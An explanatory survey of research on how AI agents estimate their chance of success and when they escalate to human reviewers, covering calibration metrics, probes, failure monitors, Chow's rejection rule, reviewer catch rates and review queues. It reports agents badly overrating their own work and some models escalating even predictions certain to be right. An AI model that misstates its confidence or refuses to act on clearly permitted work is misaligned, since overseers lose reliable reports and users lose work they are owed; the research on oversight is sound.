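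Developers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates success from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Using a probe takes little compute, but training one requires runs with known outcomes, preferably from the agent it will monitor.

A separate model can instead read the transcript of the run and estimate the chance of success. It may be a large general-purpose model or a small one trained on past runs. This works even without access to the agent's internals, but each check requires another model call.

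### Calibration and ranking

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A score of 0 means that average confidence matches the success rate in every group. The score depends somewhat on the number of groups.

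AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence scores rank successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

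A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking tasks by their risk of failure. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks. A score that gives every task a 70% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the tasks that fail from those that succeed. A score that gives 90% to each task that succeeds and 80% to each that fails ranks them correctly, even though it is poorly calibrated.

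| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With score A, any threshold escalates either every task or none. With score B, a threshold of 85% escalates exactly the 30 failures, even though the percentages are badly wrong. Developers who have past results can correct B's percentages by rescaling them without changing the ranking, but no rescaling can make A rank the tasks. Discrimination therefore matters more for escalation, although calibration still matters when a person reads the percentage or weighs it against the consequences of an error.

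### From single steps to whole runs

Researchers developed most of these methods for single answers. Scoring each of an agent's steps and multiplying the scores can give the wrong confidence for the whole run, because the outcomes of the steps may depend on each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin. Suppose one coin flip decides the outcome of two steps, and each step succeeds half the time, so a calibrated score for each is 50%. Multiplying the scores gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

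For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two outcomes. The possible error grows with the number of steps. If an agent takes 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it gets through all of them 12% of the time if the steps are independent, but 90% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Depending on how failures are spread across runs, the figure could also be zero.

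In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Lin and colleagues found that agents' steps tended to succeed or fail together, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated how often whole runs succeeded. Agents can also repair a failed step, and a tool can return wrong data even when the model's confidence is high. In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in long runs.

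Bouchard and Chauhan compared several signals on whole runs, using five models and 478 tasks that involved tools, such as changing an airline booking.

| Signal | Extra cost per task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One call | 0.69 |
| Similar actions in repeated runs | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Similar final messages in repeated runs | Three runs and six comparisons by a small model | 0.60 |
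| Same outcome in repeated runs, as judged by a second model | Three runs and three calls | 0.69 |

These averages overstate how well the signals would work in practice, because they use the best version of each signal for each model and set of tasks, chosen after the results were known. The choice of version can make a large difference. For one model on telephone support tasks, averaging the token probability over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23. Failures usually had higher first-turn scores than successes, so a developer who relied on those scores would have escalated mostly good runs.

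Probes have done well at the narrower task of detecting that an agent's last step had not taken effect. In *Claim Laundering* (2026), they reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on phone tasks, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text. A probe trained on ten labelled phone episodes did better than the model's own score. But detecting that a tap did nothing is easier than predicting whether a long run will fail.

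### How agents rate their own chances

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents estimate the chance of success before, during and after each of 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro test. Each estimate came from a separate agent built on the same model as the one doing the task. Before the task began, this separate agent could read the code and the problem description but could not run or change anything. During the task, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed fix. In a variant of the last stage, the researchers told it to search for bugs before estimating.

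| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

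All three models were badly overconfident. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, so referring every task below 70% to a human would still have missed many failures. The models also made similar mistakes. Before the runs, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and they were right in only 13% of those cases.

Estimates made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible fix draws attention away from how hard the problem is. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the run because it might not find the right name for a browser setting. After seeing a tidy piece of code, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. The difference in AUROC was in the same direction for all three models, but with only 100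 tasks, it could be due to chance for each.

A drop in confidence during a run gave little warning of failure. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but the drop was 46 percentage points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. Interrupting runs when confidence fell would have stopped successful runs at least as often as failing ones.

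Asking the models to look for bugs made all of them less overconfident, but more than doubled the cost of the review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. In one case, a fix that added a missing field to a library catalogue was given an 85% chance of being correct in an ordinary review. It was given 25% in the bug search, which found that a later part of the program would drop the field again, and the fix did fail.

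For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug search lowered estimates by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so it did not make the model better at spotting failures. Rescaling the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Because the ordinary estimates barely distinguished successes from failures, the rescaled version was probably close to score A above, with nearly every task near 35%. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for failures than for successes, which suggests that the search found real problems, but these differences could be due to chance.

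### Results for newer models

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general assistance tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration can improve without discrimination when a model's average confidence moves closer to its overall success rate but is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

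Even on customer service, most models' confidence scores were of little practical use. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the tasks with the lowest scores, accuracy on the rest rose no more than if they had dropped tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With so few tasks, the test could easily miss a small benefit.

Later models differ in whether they overrate or underrate their work. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict their scores on hidden tests of the programs they had written. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points, and their predictions correlated only weakly with their real scores. On one task based on the PHP programming language, both recognised that the work had gone badly but still predicted about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more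 than ten points. The method may explain part of this difference, because Opus 5 gave its estimate in a separate turn, while the other two gave theirs in the same turn as the work.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar difference between companies' models on questions that require research. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on straightforward questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all of its answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%, so referring only answers below 90% to humans would have missed nearly all its errors.

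Newer models are not always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models, had the worst score of all at 0.367, compared with 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Developers may be able to train agents to judge their own chances of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents when the confidence they gave at each step matched the eventual outcome. Smaller models barely predicted their failures without this training, but afterwards even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of failure. The improvement could come from recognising hard tasks, noticing mistakes, or both.

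### Two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much failure predictors depend on recognising hard tasks. In its opening example, the same agent tried two problems from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, ten times each. It solved the first problem nine times and the second once.

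Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and simply uses the task's failure rate. Every run at the first problem gets a 10% chance of failure, and every run at the second gets 90%. There are ten successes and ten failures in total, which makes 100 pairs of one success and one failure:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is at the hard problem and the success is at the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
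- In 18 pairs, both runs are at the same problem and have the same score, so each counts as half.
- In one pair, the failure is at the easy problem and the success is at the hard one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. This is a pooled AUROC, because it mixes runs at different tasks. The within-task AUROC, which compares only runs at the same task, is exactly 0.5 here. The predictor can identify which problem is hard, but it does no better than chance at identifying which of the ten attempts will fail.

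In large collections of runs, almost all pairs involve different tasks. If *w* is the share of pairs from the same task (and the same model, where there are several), then

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × AUROC between tasks

In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, *w* was at most 0.0007. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC if the ranking between tasks stayed the same. A high pooled AUROC therefore gives almost no information about whether a monitor can tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

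They confirmed this with 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on programming tasks. A predictor that used only how often the same model failed the same task on other attempts reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, as good as the best published failure predictors, which have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. When the comparison was limited to runs of the same task, its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. The pattern was similar in tests of customer service agents.

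### Warnings during a run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested predictors that use features of the run itself, such as message length, the number of errors and how often the agent repeated itself. On the Llama 3 runs, within-task AUROC rose slowly as the runs went on.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
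| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With a stronger agent built on Qwen3-Coder, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through 20 turns. Monitors from other researchers did little better. One of them, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent acted. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, however, its within-task AUROC after the first step was only 0.49 to 0.52.

Some published results also benefit from information that a live monitor would not have. Researchers often test a predictor when a run is 25% complete, a point they can identify only after the run has finished. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 when tested this way, compared with 0.57 when it saw a similar but fixed number of turns. Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates during runs at fixed fractions of the total length, which is impossible to schedule on a live run.

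Researchers have used probes to look for warnings of failure that an agent's text does not reveal. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on small models could predict failure in a simple crafting game after one round, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86. These figures pool results across tasks, so they may partly reflect the probes' ability to recognise hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested probes on two open models, each of which attempted 500 programming tasks ten times, and found an average within-task AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The probes could identify which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly, which helps to explain how a probe can recognise hard tasks. For one of the two models, the test could rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

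Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reached the same result with 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and software. They checked each run after 20,000 tokens. In their main set of runs, 88% of the agents had run tests by then and 33% had edited code. They also trained a small language model to tell successful runs from failed ones on the same task, and its within-task AUROC was 0.50. By 60,000 tokens, a simpler predictor reached 0.56, but fewer than a quarter of the runs were still going. The two studies share an author and 67,074 runs, so they are not fully independent.

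Failure may be harder to predict in more capable agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models and found that within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models. It was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in obvious ways, such as by repeating a command that does not work, while strong agents may write a convincing fix that is wrong. The models also differ in other ways, so the study does not establish that capability is the cause.

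Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how accurate a monitor must be for stopping runs early to help. They replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget, used simulated monitors of varying accuracy to stop runs at the fifth turn, and put the saved tokens toward other attempts. On one set of programming tasks, stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. Early monitors in their tests reached 0.50 to 0.55. The threshold is high because every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded.

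These thresholds depend heavily on the circumstances. On another set of tasks, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. The thresholds apply to stopping runs to save compute, whereas asking a person takes up their attention and does not have to end the run. Escalation could therefore be worthwhile with a weaker monitor, provided that the person's intervention helps.

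### Hard tasks and failing runs

A run can fail because the task is hard, the model is weak, or that particular attempt went wrong. Shi and Assunção (2026) point out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that each cause calls for a different response. A hard task may need a person, a weak model may need a stronger replacement, and a bad run may only need another try.

Assunção and colleagues tested predictors on runs by seven fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, at 500 programming tasks. A score based only on how often other models failed a task had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the first 20 steps of the run reached about 0.62. Adding those predictors to information about the task and the model improved the result by almost nothing. Each model tried each task only once, so the comparison within tasks was between different models. Assunção also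 worked on both of the October studies, so this is further evidence from the same group.

Agents often seem to fail because something goes wrong in one attempt that does not go wrong in another. In a smaller analysis of repeated attempts by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to task difficulty and 42% to differences between attempts. Current monitors rarely detect such problems early.

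For escalation, knowing that a task is hard can be enough. The household's agent pays each bill once, so a low score is a reason for the owner to check, whether it reflects an unusual bill or a mistake in that run. A pooled AUROC is the right measure when the decision is which finished cases a person should check, as long as the test cases resemble the real ones.

Task difficulty also helps in deciding which tasks to give an agent. In one replay with two million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by estimated chance of success and token use, compared with 53 when it took tasks in turn. Those estimates drew on another model's results and on known token use, which users often lack for new tasks. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that difficulty ratings and subject area alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.83 on one varied set of tasks.

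Interrupting an agent partway through a run requires evidence about that particular run. If an alarm reflects only the difficulty of the task, it could have gone off before the run began, when a person could have taken over without inspecting or undoing the agent's partial work. Such an alarm is also a poor guide to which runs to retry. It flags hard tasks, which will probably fail again, and does not flag easy tasks that have gone wrong, because their confidence scores are high.

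## Choosing the threshold

Even with a reliable confidence score, someone has to decide how low it must fall before the agent stops and asks a person. The best threshold depends on how much harm errors do, how much effort reviews take, how many errors the reviewer catches and how long cases wait for review.

### Chow's rule

Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied when a machine should decline to answer. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most of this work to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow studied pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts inputs such as printed characters into classes. A machine that has to name every character will misread some of the smudged ones, so Chow let it reject a character instead. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best rule for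 rejection and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

The same rule applies to escalation. Suppose a review costs *c*, an error costs *w*, and the agent's confidence *p* is the true chance that its action is right. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. If it escalates to a reviewer who never makes a mistake, the cost is *c*. Escalation is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*)*w*, which is the same as

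*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

If an error is five times as bad as a review, the confidence threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this threshold to show that the exact probability often doesn't matter, since 88% and 96% are both above it and lead to the same decision.

### A day of 1,000 actions

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Of these, 900 are 99% likely to be right, 80 are 90% likely and 20 are 60% likely. An error costs the company as much as 20 reviews, so the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%, and the agent should refer the 100 actions below it to a human.

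If the agent acts alone, the company can expect 9 errors among the 900 actions, 8 among the 80 and 8 among the 20, or 25 in total. The table compares the options, assuming each review costs one unit and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Actions escalated | Coverage | Errors left | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| The 20 at 60% | 98% | 17 | 20 | 340 | 360 |
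| The 100 below 95% | 90% | 9 | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| All 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Reviewing the 80 actions at 90% confidence costs 80 and prevents errors worth 160. Reviewing the other 900 would cost 900 and prevent errors worth only 180, so reviewing everything is twice as expensive as reviewing nothing.

The option with the least total loss still leaves 9 of the 25 errors, all in actions that the agent was 99% sure about. Finding each one would take 100 reviews on average. The rule leaves these actions unreviewed because an error in this example is only as bad as 20 reviews. If each error were worse than 100 reviews, as a catastrophic one would be, the same rule would send every action to a person.

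### Risk-coverage curves

To use Chow's rule, an organisation must put a number on how bad an error is, and many cannot. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) mentions a similar difficulty in putting a number on how bad it is for a driving system to hand control back to the driver. The paper instead uses coverage, which is the share of cases the system handles itself, and risk, which is the error rate among those cases. Researchers call this approach selective classification.

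A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage. To draw one, researchers sort test cases by confidence, start with the most confident and recalculate the error rate as they add the rest. In the 1,000-action example, risk is 1% at 90% coverage, 1.7% at 98% and 2.5% at 100%. If the confidence score were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at about 2.5%, and escalating more cases would not reduce the error rate among the remaining ones. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better.

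*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. An organisation can set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. The second suits a company with a fixed number of reviewers. Either choice still implies how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent one error. In the example, 90% coverage makes sense only if that number is between 10 and 100. If it were lower, the 80 actions at 90% would not be worth reviewing, and if it were higher, the other 900 would be.

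Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method that finds a threshold for a chosen maximum risk. They tested it on a program that sorted small photographs into ten categories with about 93.5% accuracy. They used about 5,000 labelled photographs to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to check it.

| Maximum risk | Measured risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |

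The method guarantees with 99.9% probability that the true risk stays below the chosen maximum, but only if later cases resemble those used to set the threshold. They may not if the agent gets new tools or new kinds of customers.

Raising the threshold can even make the remaining decisions less accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that this happens whenever some band of lower-confidence cases is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. One of its tests used film ratings, with the number of past observations as the measure of confidence. This measure worked well when the main problem was a lack of data, such as for new users, but when it was change over time, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as dropping cases at random did. An agent could have a similar problem if its confidence reflected years of success with a website that had just changed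 its layout.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) measured risk and coverage for a guard that combines fixed rules with a language model to rate the risk of a programming agent's actions. The test contained 125 actions, most of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and Turan labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. The area under the guard's risk-coverage curve was 0.374. A random ranking would have scored about 0.66, the share of dangerous actions, so the guard's ratings were far better than chance. Even so, to let no dangerous action through, the guard would have had to escalate nearly all the safe ones.

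In Turan's calculation, running an action that should have been blocked counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. The guard would probably do better on ordinary work, which contains fewer traps. The labels are also disputable, because three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous.

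### Reviewers who miss errors

Chow's rule assumes that each rejected case carries a fixed penalty and causes no further errors. Later research accounted for the person's mistakes. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing "learning to defer", which includes the human expert's decisions in the penalty that the system is trained to minimise. In their 2018 version, either the model or the expert decides each case, as *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) explains. The model can then learn to keep a case that is hard for it if the expert would probably do worse.

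An agent's reviewer more often sees a proposed action and approves or blocks it. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate is *k*, meaning that the reviewer stops a share *k* of the wrong actions. Escalating an action then costs *c* for the review, plus (1 − *k*)(1 − *p*)*w* for the errors that the reviewer misses. This is cheaper than acting alone when *c* < *k*(1 − *p*)*w*, which gives the threshold

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*kw*)

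A reviewer who catches fewer errors should therefore see fewer cases, even though a company might want to compensate for weak reviewers with more reviews. Each review by a weaker reviewer costs the same but prevents less harm, so it is worthwhile only for riskier actions.

If the company's reviewer catches half the errors, escalating the same 100 actions leaves 17 errors and costs 440. The threshold falls from 95% to 90%, which is the agent's confidence in the 80 middle actions. Reviewing those 80 no longer changes the total cost, since escalating only the other 20 also costs 440. The best policy saves 60 compared with letting the agent act alone, down from 220 with a perfect reviewer. If the catch rate were below 12.5%, even the 20 riskiest actions would not be worth reviewing.

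The catch rate may also differ between cases. Suppose the agent is 60% confident about both a refund and a database change. If the reviewer catches 90% of wrong refunds, reviewing the refund prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.4 × 20, or 7.2 reviews. If the reviewer knows little about databases and catches only 10% of wrong changes, reviewing the change prevents an expected loss of 0.8 reviews, which is less than the one review it takes. A single confidence threshold would treat both actions the same way.

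The formula leaves out correct actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake. This makes escalation look better than it is, because most escalated actions are correct (84 of the 100 in the example). The formula also treats the catch rate as constant, although reviewers may tire as their workload grows.

### Waiting for a reviewer

So far we have assumed that each review costs the same, however many there are. But a reviewer can usually handle only one case at a time, so each escalation may also delay the cases behind it.

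Suppose the company's reviewer works ten hours a day and can clear 12 cases an hour on average. The 100 escalated actions then arrive at an average of ten an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly. If the reviewer can clear *μ* cases an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from escalation to decision in this model is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
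|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

These times include the review itself, which takes five minutes on average. A 15% increase in escalations, from 100 to 115 a day, quadruples the average delay. The figures are long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty each morning would be shorter for a while.

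The reviewer also limits how much the agent can do. If the agent escalates 10% of its actions, a reviewer who clears 12 cases an hour can support fewer than 120 actions an hour, however fast the agent works. Adding a second reviewer or lowering the threshold would raise this limit.

Waiting times also depend on how much reviews vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for a single queue:

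average wait before review = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *v* is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. In the simple model above, *v* is 1, so with ten cases an hour the wait before a review begins is 25 minutes. If every review took exactly five minutes, *v* would be 0 and the wait would be half as long.

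Errors that reviewers miss can make this variation much worse, because some need long repairs later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, people need an hour to do a task themselves. With AI, they spend half an hour checking a draft, but they miss an error in 15% of drafts and have to fix it later. The average human time per task falls to 51 minutes, but waiting times get longer unless more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Above that rate, people working without AI would be so busy that the time saved matters more than the variation.

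Bartolucci and Vivo also derive a rule that a reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of being wrong exceeds *θ*/(*κK*). Here *θ* is the value of the reviewer's time, *K* is the harm from a missed error and *κ* is how quickly checking removes errors. This closely resembles the catch-rate rule, under which a person should review an action if its chance of being wrong exceeds *c*/(*kw*). Unlike *c*, *θ* rises when the queue is long, because time spent on one draft delays the others.

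As a result, people may check less when errors are more common. In one simulation, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, which lengthened the queue. The chance of error at which checking became worthwhile rose from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 20% chance of being wrong would have been checked in the quieter period but not in the busier one. This result comes entirely from the harm caused by delay, since the model doesn't include carelessness or fatigue.

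*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves a similar result for a system that decides case by case whether to escalate. The full cost of a review is the reviewer's fee plus the cost of the delay it causes, so the system should escalate fewer cases as the backlog grows. If the AI becomes less reliable, the system should generally escalate more cases at the same confidence, provided that the added risk of error outweighs the added crowding. A system with a fixed threshold cannot adjust to changes in either the backlog or the AI's reliability.

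They also show that adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a serious shortage of reviewers. Suppose the company requires a review of every action below 95% confidence. The reviewer can handle 120 cases a day, so the current 100 are manageable. If a change in the company's business pushed 150 actions a day below 95%, the backlog would keep growing unless the company broke its rule, hired another reviewer or gave the agent less work. Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right, so the real limit may be tighter.

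For some actions, a late decision is useless. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time during which someone can still undo the action. If no reviewer can respond in time, the design treats the action as denied. This prevents harm from unreviewed actions, but it also means that actions are refused when there are too few reviewers. In the example, most of the refused actions would have been right.

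### The thresholds that models apply themselves

Many agents have no explicit threshold. The model decides whether to act or refer the case to a human, and its choices imply a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, April 2026) estimated these thresholds for eight models from four families.

The experiment used records of five kinds of human decision. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call an online comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. The main results exclude the crash decisions. The six models tested on them escalated at least 68% of the time, and information about accuracy made little difference.

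In each test, the model first read a case and made a prediction. It usually also received an accuracy signal, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy and defined the implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%.

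Chow's rule can convert each threshold into the error cost that would justify it, which is 1/(1 − threshold) reviews.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

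A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so the model would usually escalate a prediction that was certain to be right. Caution did not vary consistently with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the instructions did not specify how to weigh errors against reviews. But a company that replaced one model with another could change its level of oversight without noticing. If the thresholds carried over to the 1,000-action example, GPT-5-nano would usually escalate the actions at 90%, while GPT-5-mini would usually go ahead even with those at 60%.

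To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the stated accuracy and measured how often the models escalated. They then looked up which stated accuracy had previously produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Because the self-estimates are inferred from the models' choices, they are reliable only if the models act on their own estimate as they would on a stated accuracy.

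An average can hide large errors in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in confidence has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the agent in the 1,000-action example overstated its confidence by 6 points, the actions at 90% would appear at 96% and pass the 95% threshold. The company would then escalate only 20 actions, and its costs would rise from 280 to 360.

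To correct the models' choices, the researchers next told them that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. They also let two of the models reason for longer. The table shows the share of choices that matched the best policy.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
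| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it could also reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, possibly because OpenAI does not let users turn off its reasoning entirely. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight, although the instructions contained both numbers needed for the calculation.

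Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B further (fine-tuning) on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, even for film preferences, which were not part of its training.

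When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal, the trained model's score fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model chose, because it includes cases in which errors were treated as so much worse than escalating that almost any accuracy figure led to the right choice. When an error was treated as four times as bad as escalating, the score was between 48% and 68%.

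Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to apply Chow's rule, but not to judge its own accuracy. Real agents rarely receive a reliable accuracy figure for each action, so they would need a good confidence score from another source. The experiment also used simple yes-or-no predictions and models that are now well behind the best.

### Changing the threshold during a run

An agent partway through a task can also wait before deciding whether to escalate. A few more steps may show whether it is on the right track, but they take time and money. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies this framing to a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one.

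The decision is simplest at the last step, when the agent has nothing left to learn. If the helper redoes the task and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected loss from handing over is *c* + (1 − *q*)*w*, where *c* is the loss from the handover itself and *w* is the loss from an error. The agent should hand over when its confidence is below *q* − *c*/*w*. If an error is 20 times as bad as a handover and the helper succeeds 90% of the time, the threshold is 85%. For a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, it is about 94%. The threshold is lower when the helper starts again because the helper may get wrong what the agent had right.

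Earlier in the task, a higher threshold saves resources by handing over sooner, while a lower one gives the model time to gather more evidence about whether it will succeed. Shaikh simulated a task of 40 steps with a threshold of 75% at the last step. When each step used very few resources, the best threshold before the last step rose from 2% to 8%, meaning the model should have handed over early only if it was almost certain to fail.

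When each step cost ten times as much, no single threshold would have been right throughout the task. The best threshold was close to 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% near step 37 and then began to rise again. Finishing the task had become so expensive that the model should have handed it over immediately, but once most of the cost had been incurred, it was better to continue.

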